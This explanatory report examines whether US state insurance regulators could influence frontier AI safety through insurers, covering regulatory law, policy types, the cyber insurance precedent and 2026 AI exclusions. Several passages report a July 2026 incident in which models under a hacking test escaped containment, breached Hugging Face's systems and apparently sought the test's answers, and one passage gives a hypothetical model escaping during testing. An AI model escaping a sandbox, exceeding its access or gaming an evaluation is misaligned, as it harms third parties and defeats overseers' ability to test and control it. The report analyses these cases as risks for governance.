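# State insurance regulators and the oversight of frontier AI risk

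## How state insurance regulation works and how it could reach an AI developer

State insurance regulators license insurance companies in the United States, review their policies and prices, and check that they can pay claims. They have authority over insurers, not AI developers, but several legal scholars and policy analysts have proposed insurance as a way to govern frontier developers. These are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two precedents: fire insurers founded the private body that drafts American fire codes, and car insurers funded the institute whose crash tests have shaped vehicle design. If insurers can set safety rules for the AI companies they cover, state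 regulators, who set rules for insurers, might come to influence how those companies test, secure and release their models.

### Why the states regulate insurance

In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), the Supreme Court held that insurance was not interstate commerce, which left its regulation to the states rather than Congress. The Court overturned that holding in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944), which put the states' authority in doubt. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) proposed a bill to remove that doubt, according to its publication *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (2024). Congress passed a version of the bill in 1945 as the McCarran-Ferguson Act.

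The Act places "the business of insurance, and every person engaged therein" under state law (United States Code, *Regulation of Insurance*, 2023). A frontier developer that buys a liability policy is a customer of that business, and the purchase alone does not bring it under the authority of the insurance commissioner, who heads the state's insurance regulator. Commissioners get their powers from their own state's insurance code, not from the Act. A state legislature can add to those powers, as New York's did when it gave its insurance and banking regulator direct authority over large AI developers.

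Congress also shielded state insurance laws from federal statutes that do not specifically relate to insurance, and gave insurers a partial exemption from antitrust law where states regulate them. This exemption lets competing insurers pool loss data and use common policy wording through bodies such as the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies took effect on January 1, 2026.

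The United States has no federal insurance regulator comparable to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025) explains. Congress created a Federal Insurance Office inside the Treasury in 2010. That office monitors the sector, but the NAIC says it does not supervise insurers, license companies or approve products.

### What a commissioner does

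A state's insurance commissioner decides which companies may sell insurance there and can act against those that break the state's rules. Insurers file their policy forms, which are the contract text and any endorsements that expand or narrow it, and the commissioner's staff check them against state law. The staff also check premium rates, which usually must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Rates are unfairly discriminatory if an insurer charges two customers different prices without a difference in expected cost to justify it. Examiners check whether the insurer has enough capital and reserves to pay what it has promised, and other staff review how it sells policies and handles claims.

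State insurance regulation exists to protect the people who buy insurance. A person injured by an AI system usually has no relationship with the developer's insurer, and state insurance codes generally do not require a commissioner to make a policyholder's business safer for third parties. In the NAIC's *Regulator*, regulators describe their job as ensuring that forms and rates comply with state laws and enforcing the laws on company conduct. CSIS observes that they monitor solvency and consumer protection and do not generally direct which risks insurers take on. A commissioner who wanted to pursue AI safety would therefore have to justify it under the existing purposes of insurance regulation. Some justifications are plausible. An insurer that covers an AI company without understanding what the company does may be charging an inadequate premium or endangering its own solvency.

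The NAIC exists largely to coordinate the state regulators, because a national industry would find it hard to deal with fifty of them acting separately. The commissioners founded it in 1871, according to the NAIC's *Our Story*, and the chief regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories govern it. Its model laws have no force in a state until its legislature enacts them, a process that the Congressional Research Service calls lengthy and uncertain. The NAIC also drafts model bulletins, which a commissioner can issue as guidance on existing law without waiting for the legislature.

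More than 1,000 insurers sold property and casualty insurance, which includes liability insurance, in the United States in 2023, but the 25 largest groups wrote 71 percent of the premiums. When a few of these groups change their policy wording, the change affects a large part of American business.

### What "AI insurance regulation" usually means

State insurance departments have worked on AI for years, but mostly on insurers' own use of it to set prices, decide claims and detect fraud, rather than on the safety of AI models. *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*, by Lawson, Wang and Hopkins, reports NAIC surveys in which 92 percent of health insurers, 88 percent of auto insurers, 70 percent of home insurers and 58 percent of life insurers said they were using AI or planned to. Nearly a third of the health insurers did not regularly test their models for bias. The worry is that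 an algorithm will price people unfairly or turn down valid claims. One pending suit accuses the health insurer Cigna of using AI to deny medical claims without proper review.

The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin on AI addresses insurers' use of the technology. So does its pilot program for evaluating insurers' AI, which the association is now expanding, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. California's insurance department also asked insurers about their own systems when it requested information about AI in November 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026) opposes a federal moratorium on state AI rules because a moratorium would restrict oversight of how insurers use AI.

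Colorado, for example, divides oversight of AI between its attorney general and its insurance commissioner. In 2026 the legislature gave the attorney general broad authority over AI but exempted the insurance sector, because a 2021 law had already put insurers' use of AI under the commissioner. The commissioner, Michael Conway, told S&P Global (2026) that the industry was "exceptionally happy" to stay with the regulator it knew. The exemption did not give him authority over AI companies.

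Insurance regulation and frontier AI oversight overlap at one point, where insurers buy models from outside vendors. Insurance departments do not directly regulate those vendors. An NAIC working group has adopted a definition of "third party" that covers any nongovernmental supplier of data, models or outputs for insurance activities, and Lawson and colleagues expected a model law to follow in 2026, possibly with licensing. Read broadly, such a law could apply to a frontier developer whose model an insurer uses to sort claims. It would still cover only how the model treats policyholders, not whether the model could help someone attack a water system.

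### Admitted insurers, surplus lines and captives

How much a commissioner can demand depends on the kind of insurer that wrote the policy. An admitted insurer holds a certificate of authority from the state and is fully subject to the state's laws, including those on rates and policy forms. If the insurer fails, a state guaranty fund at least partly protects its policyholders.

Surplus lines insurers have no such certificate in the customer's state. States allow them to operate because no admitted company will insure some risks; New York passed the first law allowing the practice in 1890. According to a draft NAIC handbook, these insurers are generally free of rate and form regulation, and no guaranty fund protects their customers. The customer's state regulates these sales mainly through the broker, who needs a license and must check that the insurer is eligible. The insurer's home state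 oversees its solvency, or the NAIC does so through a listing process if the insurer is based outside the United States. According to the NAIC's *Surplus Lines* (2025), the market took in $131 billion in premiums in 2024, 12 percent of all property and casualty business, and Lloyd's of London syndicates wrote about a sixth of that total.

New kinds of cover tend to start in surplus lines because they have no loss history and ordinary actuarial methods cannot price them, though they may move to the admitted market once enough data exists. AI liability cover fits this description closely, and Lloyd's syndicates back Armilla AI, one of the first specialist sellers. So a commissioner's powers over policy wording and price are likely to be weakest while insurers are working out what to ask of AI companies.

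A captive is an insurance company owned by the business it insures, which makes the arrangement essentially self-insurance. The NAIC's *Captive Insurance Companies* (2026) puts the number worldwide at about 8,000 and reports that roughly 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies have one. More than 70 jurisdictions have captive laws and compete for the business. Bermuda is the largest, and Vermont leads within the United States. In a presentation for the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL, 2021), Vermont's director of captive insurance explained that a captive needs a license only where it is domiciled, and that its regulator concentrates on the business plan and solvency. For AI safety, the ownership matters more than the light regulation, because an insurer owned by its only customer has no independent interest in telling that customer to be careful.

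### The policies that could pay for AI harm

A frontier developer can have some cover for AI harm without a special AI policy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) identifies three ordinary business policies that might cover a claim against a developer. Trout has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover. Directors and officers insurance should be considered alongside these three policies, since insurers have begun to file AI exclusions for it as well.

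| Policy | What it ordinarily covers | An AI claim it might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability | Injury to other people and damage to their physical property | An AI agent built into a machine hurts a bystander |
| Technology errors and omissions | Financial loss from a faulty technology product or service | An agent gives wrong information, puts a bug into a client's code or makes a transaction in breach of contract |
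| Cyber | Data breaches and attacks on computer systems | An agent opens a security hole or makes a breach worse (few cyber policies would respond) |
| Directors and officers | Claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it | Shareholders sue the board for ignoring a known danger in a model |

Few of these policies mention AI. The industry uses the term "silent AI" for losses that a policy neither names nor excludes, and that the insurer may therefore have to pay. Courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favor. In late 2025, Trout found that brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from false statements by chatbots and copyright claims. That expectation is now less reliable because insurers have been getting permission throughout 2026 to exclude AI.

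Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Many also cap what the insurer will pay for a single error, however many people sue over it. The contracts that commissioners review therefore mostly do not cover the harms that worry people most about frontier AI.

### From commissioner to insurer to developer

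*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, by the University of Houston law professor Weil (2026), gives the fullest recent account of how insurance could govern AI companies. Under this proposal, the government would set a minimum amount of liability cover for developers and check that insurers follow the usual solvency and conduct rules. Insurers would judge how dangerous a developer's activities are, price the policy accordingly and write safety rules into the contract. This appeals because the regulator needs no expertise in AI, and insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk.

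In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models in a sealed environment with their safeguards switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that contained them, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. Under this scheme, an insurer covering OpenAI could have required, as a term of the policy, that outside engineers inspect the containment before any such test. The commissioner would have a less direct role, perhaps reviewing the policy wording that includes this term, or asking during a solvency examination how the insurer had assessed OpenAI's testing.

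For that to happen, the commissioner must first have authority over the insurer on this subject. Commissioners have this authority over admitted insurers, but it is mostly a power to refuse, for example by rejecting a policy form or a rate. A commissioner would ordinarily need new authority from the legislature to make a company insure AI developers or attach particular safety conditions, and an insurer that dislikes the regulator's demands can stop offering the coverage.

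The insurer must then be willing and able to supervise its customer. It has good tools for this. Trout's list, which draws on earlier work by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, includes deductibles that leave part of each loss with the customer, premiums that vary with the customer's own risk, inspections, refusal to cover those who do not meet a standard, and refusal to pay when a customer has broken the policy's terms. Aviation insurers, for example, have long made cover depend on the airworthiness of the plane and the qualifications of the pilot. But an insurer has to be able to assess a risk before it can attach conditions to it. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that limited releases of the strongest models and outdated public benchmarks had left underwriters unable to evaluate frontier models. A liability insurer pays for lawsuits, so it may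 also encourage a company to reduce them without reducing harm, for instance by keeping no record of its own mistakes, where that is cheaper than real precaution. Trout treats this as the worst way for insurance to fail as a regulator.

Weil argues that insurers can deal with the difficulty of assessing AI developers. They can hire the same specialists anyone else would, base premiums on observable things such as training compute and safety evaluations, and charge more when a developer is hard to assess, which rewards openness. This is persuasive if the developer has to buy the policy, but if insurance is voluntary, a surcharge for secrecy is just as likely to make the developer decline the policy as to make it more open.

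The developer's need for cover is therefore the most doubtful part of the arrangement. A company has reason to buy liability insurance only if courts might hold it liable and the policy is worth more to it than the freedom it gives up. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to a copyright settlement of $1.5 billion, five times that sum, and is paying it from its own balance sheet. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial liability cover, whereas Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions and can do without it. A smaller developer may be judgment-proof, meaning that its assets would run out before it had paid for a disaster, so its owners would gain little from insuring a loss the company would never fully pay. Weil's scheme therefore includes a legal duty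 to insure, but a commissioner relying on the ordinary powers of the office has no such duty to enforce.

Pressure from the developer's own customers is a weak substitute. According to Trout, a developer practically needs general liability and cyber policies to sell to large businesses, so even a rich one has some reason to keep an insurer satisfied. But these are ordinary policies, and an insurer cares about its client's conduct only where it could lead to losses the insurer might have to pay.

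Insurers could also put pressure on developers through deployers, the businesses that use or sell products built on a developer's model. Deployers' insurers might insist that they use only models that meet some standard, and developers would have to respond to the lost sales. But deployers currently have less bargaining power than developers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. CSIS reports that even large deployers accept terms they would refuse from any other supplier, because they have so few frontier models to choose from.

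Even if everything held, the conditions would still follow the insurer's exposure, and Weil concedes that extreme catastrophes would hardly affect the premium, since an insurer cannot pay out more than it has. The argument for using insurance anyway is that tighter security against model theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of AI agents reduce ordinary claims and also make the worst outcomes less likely. This argument is convincing for the July incident, which was a failure of containment. It is weaker for a danger that produces no small losses first, because insurers would have no earlier claims to prompt them to act.

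### Three things "overseer" can mean

An "overseer" can be an official with direct legal authority to demand documents from AI developers, order them to act and penalize them for refusing. New York has legislated for a version of this. The office is part of the insurance regulator, but its authority comes from a statute about AI and doesn't depend on developers buying insurance.

In a second sense, the commissioner oversees developers through the terms of their insurance, as just described. A developer can refuse those terms and go without coverage, so the strength of this oversight depends on how much it wants the policy.

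The third kind works by letting insurers withdraw cover. In 2012, for example, the United States and its European allies cut tankers carrying Iranian oil off from the liability insurance that nearly all major oil terminals require, and Iran's exports fell sharply. CSIS argues that American insurers are now "regulating by withdrawal" in AI, because an activity that many businesses cannot insure is effectively forbidden to them. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and commissioners had reportedly approved over 80 percent of such requests by April.

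Withdrawing coverage worked with the tankers because ports demanded proof of insurance, but no one demands it before a company trains a frontier model. A hospital or an accounting firm may well drop an AI product that its insurer will not cover, which would reduce the developer's sales but would not show it what to fix. An insurer that excludes all AI losses also has no reason to inspect anyone's containment. A commissioner who approves such an exclusion therefore gives up the chance to influence developers through that policy's terms.

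## Whether insurers make their customers safer: the theory and the cyber insurance record

Insurance for AI losses lets a regulator influence developers only if insurers use it to make developers more careful. Economists have traditionally expected insurance to make companies less careful, because a company that knows someone else will pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one, a problem called moral hazard. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can overcome this problem, and that in some areas they could regulate safety better than the government.

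They argue that insurers have both the information and the financial incentive to make their customers safer. In *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a shorter version of the article published by the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue explain that government agencies often inspect only a small sample of an industry's conduct, and courts hear only what the parties present. An insurer sees the applications and claims of all its customers. Once a customer has paid the premium, every covered accident that doesn't happen saves the insurer money. An insurer that finds a precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents can also require it, cut the premium and win customers from its rivals.

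One of their examples is Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps the police recover stolen cars. The device also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so owners get only part of the benefit and buy too few. An insurer that covers many cars gets more of the benefit, so auto insurers offered discounts, often of 20 percent, to owners who installed one.

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers find it hard to reduce risk below what it would be without insurance. Most of their methods only offset carelessness that insurance causes. A deductible, for example, leaves a driver to pay the first $500 of any damage, but a driver with no insurance would pay for all of it. Competition can also discourage prevention. Trout writes that Abraham and Schwarcz point out that an insurer may spend money making a customer safer and then lose that customer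 to a rival, which can charge less because the work is already done.

There is evidence on both sides. Among the studies Trout collects, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer. Shauhin Talesh (2015) found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits rather than on treating their staff better.

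### When insurance reduces harm

Trout's December 2025 paper examines when insurers reduce harm and when they increase it. Trout works for an AI insurer, but he says that he finished the research before joining the company and that the company did not fund it.

In his model, insurance changes a company's behavior in two ways. Moral hazard makes the company less careful, and this effect grows with the amount the policy would pay. The insurer's efforts to prevent losses make the company more careful. Insurance reduces harm only if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard:

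net effect on care = care gained from the insurer's loss prevention − care lost to moral hazard

If a company already takes every precaution worth its cost, an insurer has no worthwhile precautions to add. Trout finds several reasons why frontier AI developers would take too few. They are racing for a very large market. Safety research is expensive, and competitors can use much of it for free. A serious accident at one developer would damage the reputation of them all, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the reputation of the nuclear industry, so each has some reason to leave the cost of prevention to the others. The company most willing to hurry is also probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

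Insurers are outside this race, and the law requires them to hold capital for bad years. But competition can distort their decisions too. According to Trout, they tend to charge high premiums for a new risk at first, though in a competitive market they might underprice it to win customers and collect claims data sooner.

He sees the most room for improvement in rare disasters that hurt people other than the developer's customers. Customers can leave a company whose product fails, which gives it a reason to be careful even without insurance, but bystanders cannot put that pressure on it. One of his examples is a model that escapes to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a smaller accident of this kind.

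Liability law limits how much insurers can do to make AI companies safer. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) wrote that insurance without liability would probably not make these companies bear the costs they impose on others. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer's insurer has a reason to care only if a court might hold the developer responsible. Trout concedes that insurers also have more trouble reducing losses that criminals cause.

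### A developer that cannot pay for a disaster

The best-known reason for a company to take too little care is that it could never pay for the harm in full. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $300 million a year would halve that chance. Expected harm, which is the loss multiplied by its probability, would fall from $1 billion a year to $500 million. That reduction is larger than the cost of the precaution, so the precaution is worth taking for society.

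The developer, however, can't lose more than the $10 billion it has, so its expected loss is $100 million a year and the precaution saves it only $50 million. On financial grounds, it won't spend the $300 million. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* adds that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company and use up its insurance, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger it gets.

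Suppose the developer also has $20 billion of insurance on top of its assets. If the policy is priced accurately, the premium before the insurer's expenses and profit is 1 percent of $20 billion, or $200 million a year. Taking the precaution cuts the premium to $100 million. With the $50 million from before, the total saving is $150 million.

| Who bears the loss | Most they can lose | Expected yearly loss | Saved by halving the chance |
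|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $100 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| The developer without insurance | $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| The developer and its insurer together | $30 billion | $300 million | $150 million |

Insurance has tripled the developer's financial incentive to be careful, but the precaution still costs twice what it saves. The policy would change the developer's decision only if halving the risk cost between $50 million and $150 million a year. To justify the $300 million precaution, the developer and insurer would together need $60 billion at stake. That would require a $50 billion policy, far more than any company can buy.

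Even this partial improvement requires the insurer to notice the precaution. If the insurer bases the premium on the developer's revenue, the developer pays $200 million whether or not it is careful, and the precaution saves it only the original $50 million. Smaller accidents could even become more likely, because a developer saves nothing by preventing a $5 billion accident if its policy pays from the first dollar and its premium never changes.

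The developer would also have little reason to spend $200 million a year on a policy that pays out only after a disaster has bankrupted it. Trout therefore proposes making insurance compulsory for the few developers at the frontier. Some evidence from other industries supports this. He reports that studies of environmental harm strongly support the idea that companies take less care when they could not pay for the damage, and cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can help.

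A developer with more than $100 billion in assets that courts could reach, however, would save the full $500 million itself, so it should take the precaution without any insurance. Trout accepts that insurers would do little to change the richest developers' incentives in this way. For these developers, his argument depends on the race, the underfunded research and the overconfidence.

### What insurers can do, and when they do it

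Besides setting prices and conditions and refusing cover or payment, insurers can help their customers directly. *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, by Baker and Swedloff, also lists loss prevention services, research and education, and engagement with public regulators among the ways liability insurers regulate. An AI insurer could send engineers to advise a developer on containment, or fund safety research and share the results with all its customers. It could also lobby for stricter rules, as auto insurers did for airbags.

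Ben-Shahar and Logue describe a cheaper method than checking everything in advance. The insurer accepts the answers on an application form and examines them closely only if the customer later makes a claim. If the customer gave a false answer that mattered to the insurer's decision, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. This gives applicants a reason to tell the truth, but it doesn't help when an applicant doesn't know that its security is poor.

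Most of these activities cost money, and insurers often decide they aren't worth the expense. Trout's review of the research suggests when insurers are likely to undertake them.

| | Insurers tend to do more | Insurers tend to do less |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A few large companies | Many small companies or consumers |
| Size of the policy | More than about $100 million | Small limits |
| Kind of loss | Rare disasters that could ruin the insurer | Small, frequent losses that build up claims data |
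| Delay before claims | Short | Decades, as with asbestos |
| Technology | Stable | Fast-changing, or under attack by people who adapt |
| Liability law | Clear and strict | Open to argument about who was at fault |
| Type of insurer | A specialist, or a mutual (which its policyholders own) | A general insurer |
| Competition | Little | Strong competition on price |

American Nuclear Insurers has most of these advantages. It covers only the nuclear power industry and has a monopoly on some of the cover that the law requires. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find. Nuclear insurers also had to estimate the danger with very little data. In the 1970s they estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, according to Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical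 for AI Governance* (2026). The estimate in the latest government report at the time was one per 20,000 years. Serious incidents have since become much rarer, and Trout credits insurers with a good part of the improvement. But the federal government inspects the same plants, so it is hard to say how much the insurers contributed.

Frontier AI developers are few and large, which should encourage insurers to study each one closely. Most other conditions are unfavorable. The technology changes quickly, courts have hardly begun to decide who is liable for what, and the policies are small. CSIS reports that specialist AI cover stops at $25 million to $50 million per customer, while insurers told Trout that a policy starts to get special attention at about $100 million.

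### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance, because its insurers also started with little claims data and a technology that kept changing. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces the market to a 2002 California law that made companies disclose thefts of personal data. People who learned that their data had been stolen could then sue, and companies wanted insurance for the legal costs. A 2015 Ponemon Institute study found that legal costs averaged $1.07 million per breached company, compared with $170,000 for notifying the people affected.

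The federal government hoped that cyber insurance would also improve security. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security invited experts to Washington to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Insurers were supposed to learn from claims which security measures worked, then offer lower premiums to customers who adopted them. They could update their requirements at each annual renewal, while a government regulation might take many years to pass.

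The cyber insurance market has grown. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, give its size in the United States as $16.6 billion and expect AI insurance to develop in the same way. They may well be right that the supply of AI cover will grow, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurance has done little to make its customers' computer systems more secure.

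Part of the trouble is that insurers seldom look closely at those systems. Instead, they send the customer a long questionnaire with questions such as whether it encrypts its data and uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). A company can truthfully answer yes to both and still have badly configured encryption, or old accounts that open with a password alone. Insurers have tried working with technology firms on better assessments. But brokers and customers want the process to be quick and unintrusive, as Schwarcz and Wolff write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), and an insurer that insists on more may lose the business to a competitor.

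Insurers can't tell how secure a customer is, so most set the premium by the customer's revenue and industry. A hospital that spends heavily on security may therefore pay as much as a similar one that spends very little. As in the example of the developer, a premium set this way gives the hospital no extra reason to take precautions.

Better information would not have made discounts very persuasive either, because cyber insurance is cheap compared with security. Trout puts the typical premium at 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the policy's maximum payout. A company with $10 million of cover would pay $5,000 to $50,000 a year, so a 20 percent discount would save it at most $10,000, which is not enough to pay for one security engineer. For a company that needs the policy to win contracts, a threat to refuse cover is likely to have more influence than a discount.

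In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced a sudden increase in claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They had not expected it, and they doubled or tripled the premiums of many customers. Claims were already rising before the pandemic, to which Trout attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021. New York's financial regulator surveyed insurers and found that the number of ransomware claims rose by 180 percent between early 2018 and late 2019. Trout also notes that losses and premiums later came down.

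Insurance may even have encouraged the attackers. *The Dark Side of Insurance*, by Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat (2023), argues that when insurers pay ransoms they fund more attacks, which increases the demand for insurance. Avraham and Porat suspect that insurers as a group may have little interest in ending this cycle. Insurers' losses in 2019 and 2020 make this less plausible, although they could recover some of those losses afterwards through higher premiums.

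Cyber insurers have also limited lawsuits in ways that don't prevent harm. After an attack, the insurer often supplies the lawyers who oversee the investigation. These lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards the company had, because the people suing it might obtain the document. Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff on this point and adds that the lawyers sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company itself. The company then learns less about how to prevent the next attack, and insurers can't learn from their own claims records which safeguards work.

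An AI insurer could have the same effect. If OpenAI's insurer had expected lawsuits after the July incident, it might have wanted the company's engineers to write as little as possible about how the models got out.

### The case for the cyber insurers

Multi-factor authentication is the main example of cyber insurers improving security. In the 2010s, insurers worried that they could not assess the risk of attacks, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits this worry with making such safeguards standard. CSIS argues that for years cyber insurers' demands determined what corporate security looked like in practice, yet it also says the market never developed a way to verify what customers told insurers. Both claims could be true if many companies adopted the safeguards on insurers' questionnaires but nobody checked how well they worked.

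Trout replied to Schwarcz and Wolff in January 2026. He argues that cyber insurers have recently begun to solve the information problem by continuously scanning customers' systems, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the relevant data. Insurers have also agreed on requirements such as multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. Trout thinks this shows that insurers can find precautions that remain useful even as attackers change their methods.

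Continuous scanning is better than a yearly form. He suggests that insurers could do the equivalent for AI by attacking a model themselves and seeing how it responds, which is far cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor. This could work well for a customer service chatbot. It would have been less useful before the July incident, because the failure was in the environment meant to contain the models. An insurer would need access to the developer's internal systems to find that kind of weakness, and a developer with other ways to pay for its losses could refuse.

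Trout also argues that crude pricing is better than none. A premium based on a company's size and how widely it deploys its models rises as the company does more, so it should discourage excessive activity even if it doesn't reward care. The logic is sound, but the premiums are small. From conversations with insurers, he estimates that they might charge a developer 6 to 10 percent of the limit for catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. At 10 percent, $300 million of cover would cost $30 million a year, which is unlikely to slow down a company that spends billions on computing power.

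Cyber insurers' profits do not show that they make their customers safer either, because an insurer can make money without reducing its customers' risk. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims that year. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers can price a new and uncertain risk well enough in total. He acknowledges that it is little evidence that they can tell a careful customer from a careless one, and that the profits also reflect exclusions and low limits for catastrophic attacks.

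There are few good measurements of cyber insurance's effect on security. Talesh and Bryan Cunningham studied insurers' use of big data and AI in 2021 and concluded that the new tools had barely changed what insurers did. That finding concerns insurers' methods and doesn't show how often hackers succeed. A better test would compare break-ins at similar companies with and without insurance, but the results could still mislead, because careful companies may be more likely to buy a policy and insurers may be more likely to accept them.

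On present evidence, Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger argument about premiums, which for most of the market's history did not reward good security. They are less convincing when they dismiss insurers altogether, because insurers' demand for multi-factor authentication probably reached many companies that no security regulator supervised. Both sides agree that the law should require AI companies to disclose incidents and safeguards, since insurers will not reliably collect this information on their own. In cybersecurity, Congress did not order companies in critical industries to report attacks until 2022, twenty years after California's law on data theft.

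### What New York and Lloyd's required

Regulators set some rules for how insurers handled cyber risk. Lloyd's of London, which supervises the insurers in its market, began with policy wording. Many older policies did not say clearly whether they covered a cyberattack, and the disputes could be expensive. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion after the NotPetya attack, much of it under ordinary property insurance, and did not reach a final settlement with its insurers until January 2024. In July 2019 Lloyd's told its insurers to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses. The requirement applied to property policies from January 2020 and to other kinds in stages after that.

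The order changed contracts but did not require any business to improve its security. An insurer could comply by excluding all cyber losses. A business that lost its cover could buy a separate cyber policy, but would then have to answer the insurer's questions about passwords and backups. The order may therefore have improved security indirectly, by sending businesses to specialist insurers. The AI exclusions of 2026 could do the same only if there were enough specialist AI insurers to meet the demand.

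New York regulates security directly. In 2017 its Department of Financial Services, which supervises both insurers and banks, introduced a cybersecurity regulation called Part 500. Companies licensed by the department must, among other things, put someone in charge of information security, use multi-factor authentication, report serious incidents within 72 hours and certify every year that they comply. They must also set security standards for outside suppliers that handle their data. The department strengthened the regulation in 2023 and has also enforced it. In 2021 the brokerage National Securities Corporation, which held a New York insurance license, agreed to pay $3 million after the department found several failings, including gaps in its multi-factor authentication.

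Part 500 covers the security of an insurer's own computers. In February 2021 the department addressed the security of insurers' customers in its Cyber Insurance Risk Framework, a circular letter to the property and casualty insurers it licenses. The letter told insurers to measure each customer's security rigorously, using outside assessments as well as questionnaires, and to hire people with the expertise to do so. It also advised insurers to teach customers about security and require them to notify the police after an attack, and it recommended against paying ransoms. The department warned that an insurer that measured security poorly could end up covering organizations that used insurance as a substitute for security.

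The framework is the closest thing to a model for a commissioner who wants to influence AI developers through their insurers. It shows that a regulator can connect the safety of an insurer's customers to the insurer's own financial health without new legislation. But the framework was guidance, and it set no minimum level of security that customers had to meet before they could buy a policy. It also did not cover surplus lines insurers, which according to Trout write the largest and most complex cyber policies. Its effect is hard to determine because ransomware losses were already pushing insurers to ask more of their customers when it came out.

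Part 500 has the best claim to have changed how companies behaved, because a licensed company that ignored it could face a penalty. Insurers' demand for multi-factor authentication reached a much wider range of businesses, but they pressed it hardest after heavy losses, and security specialists already recommended it. AI has no precaution that is as widely accepted. Schwarcz and Wolff found little agreement on how to make AI systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing, and CSIS reported in 2026 that broadly accepted standards were still missing. A commissioner could tell insurers to assess a developer's containment as rigorously as New York wanted them to assess passwords, but the insurers would first have to work out what counts as good containment.

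## Approving policy wording: the AI exclusions of 2026

Commissioners review policy forms, which gives them a say in the wording of insurance contracts. An insurer would have to write any safety condition for an AI company into that wording. Insurers have filed thousands of AI exclusions with the states since August 2025. An exclusion removes cover whether or not the customer is careful. A commissioner could try to change that by approving an exclusion only if it kept cover for customers who met a safety standard.

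### How states review a policy form

Most general liability insurers base their policies on ISO's standard forms, as Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?*. ISO, owned by the data company Verisk, drafts an endorsement and files it with the states. Each insurer then files to adopt it or files its own version, and its underwriters decide which customers' policies will include the endorsement.

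States review these filings under different systems. In a prior approval state, the insurer needs the regulator's consent before using a form. There is usually a deadline, and if the regulator doesn't object by then, the form is legally treated as approved, which insurers call deemed approval. New York's insurance law, for example, gives the superintendent thirty days to reject a property or casualty form as misleading or contrary to public policy. In a file-and-use state, the insurer can use the form upon filing or after a short wait, and the regulator can still object later.

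Both systems favor the insurer when the regulator is busy. Insurers filed about 13,000 property and casualty forms in January 2026, an average of about 250 per state, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* by Big "I", a trade association for independent insurance agents. Its figures come from Insuraviews, which analyzes insurers' filings.

State laws generally let a commissioner refuse a form that breaks a statute, misleads the buyer or offends public policy. These grounds concern the fairness and legality of the contract and do not ordinarily include the safety of the customer's products. In practice, a commissioner who objects tells the insurer why, and the insurer can amend the form and file it again, which gives the commissioner some room to negotiate the wording.

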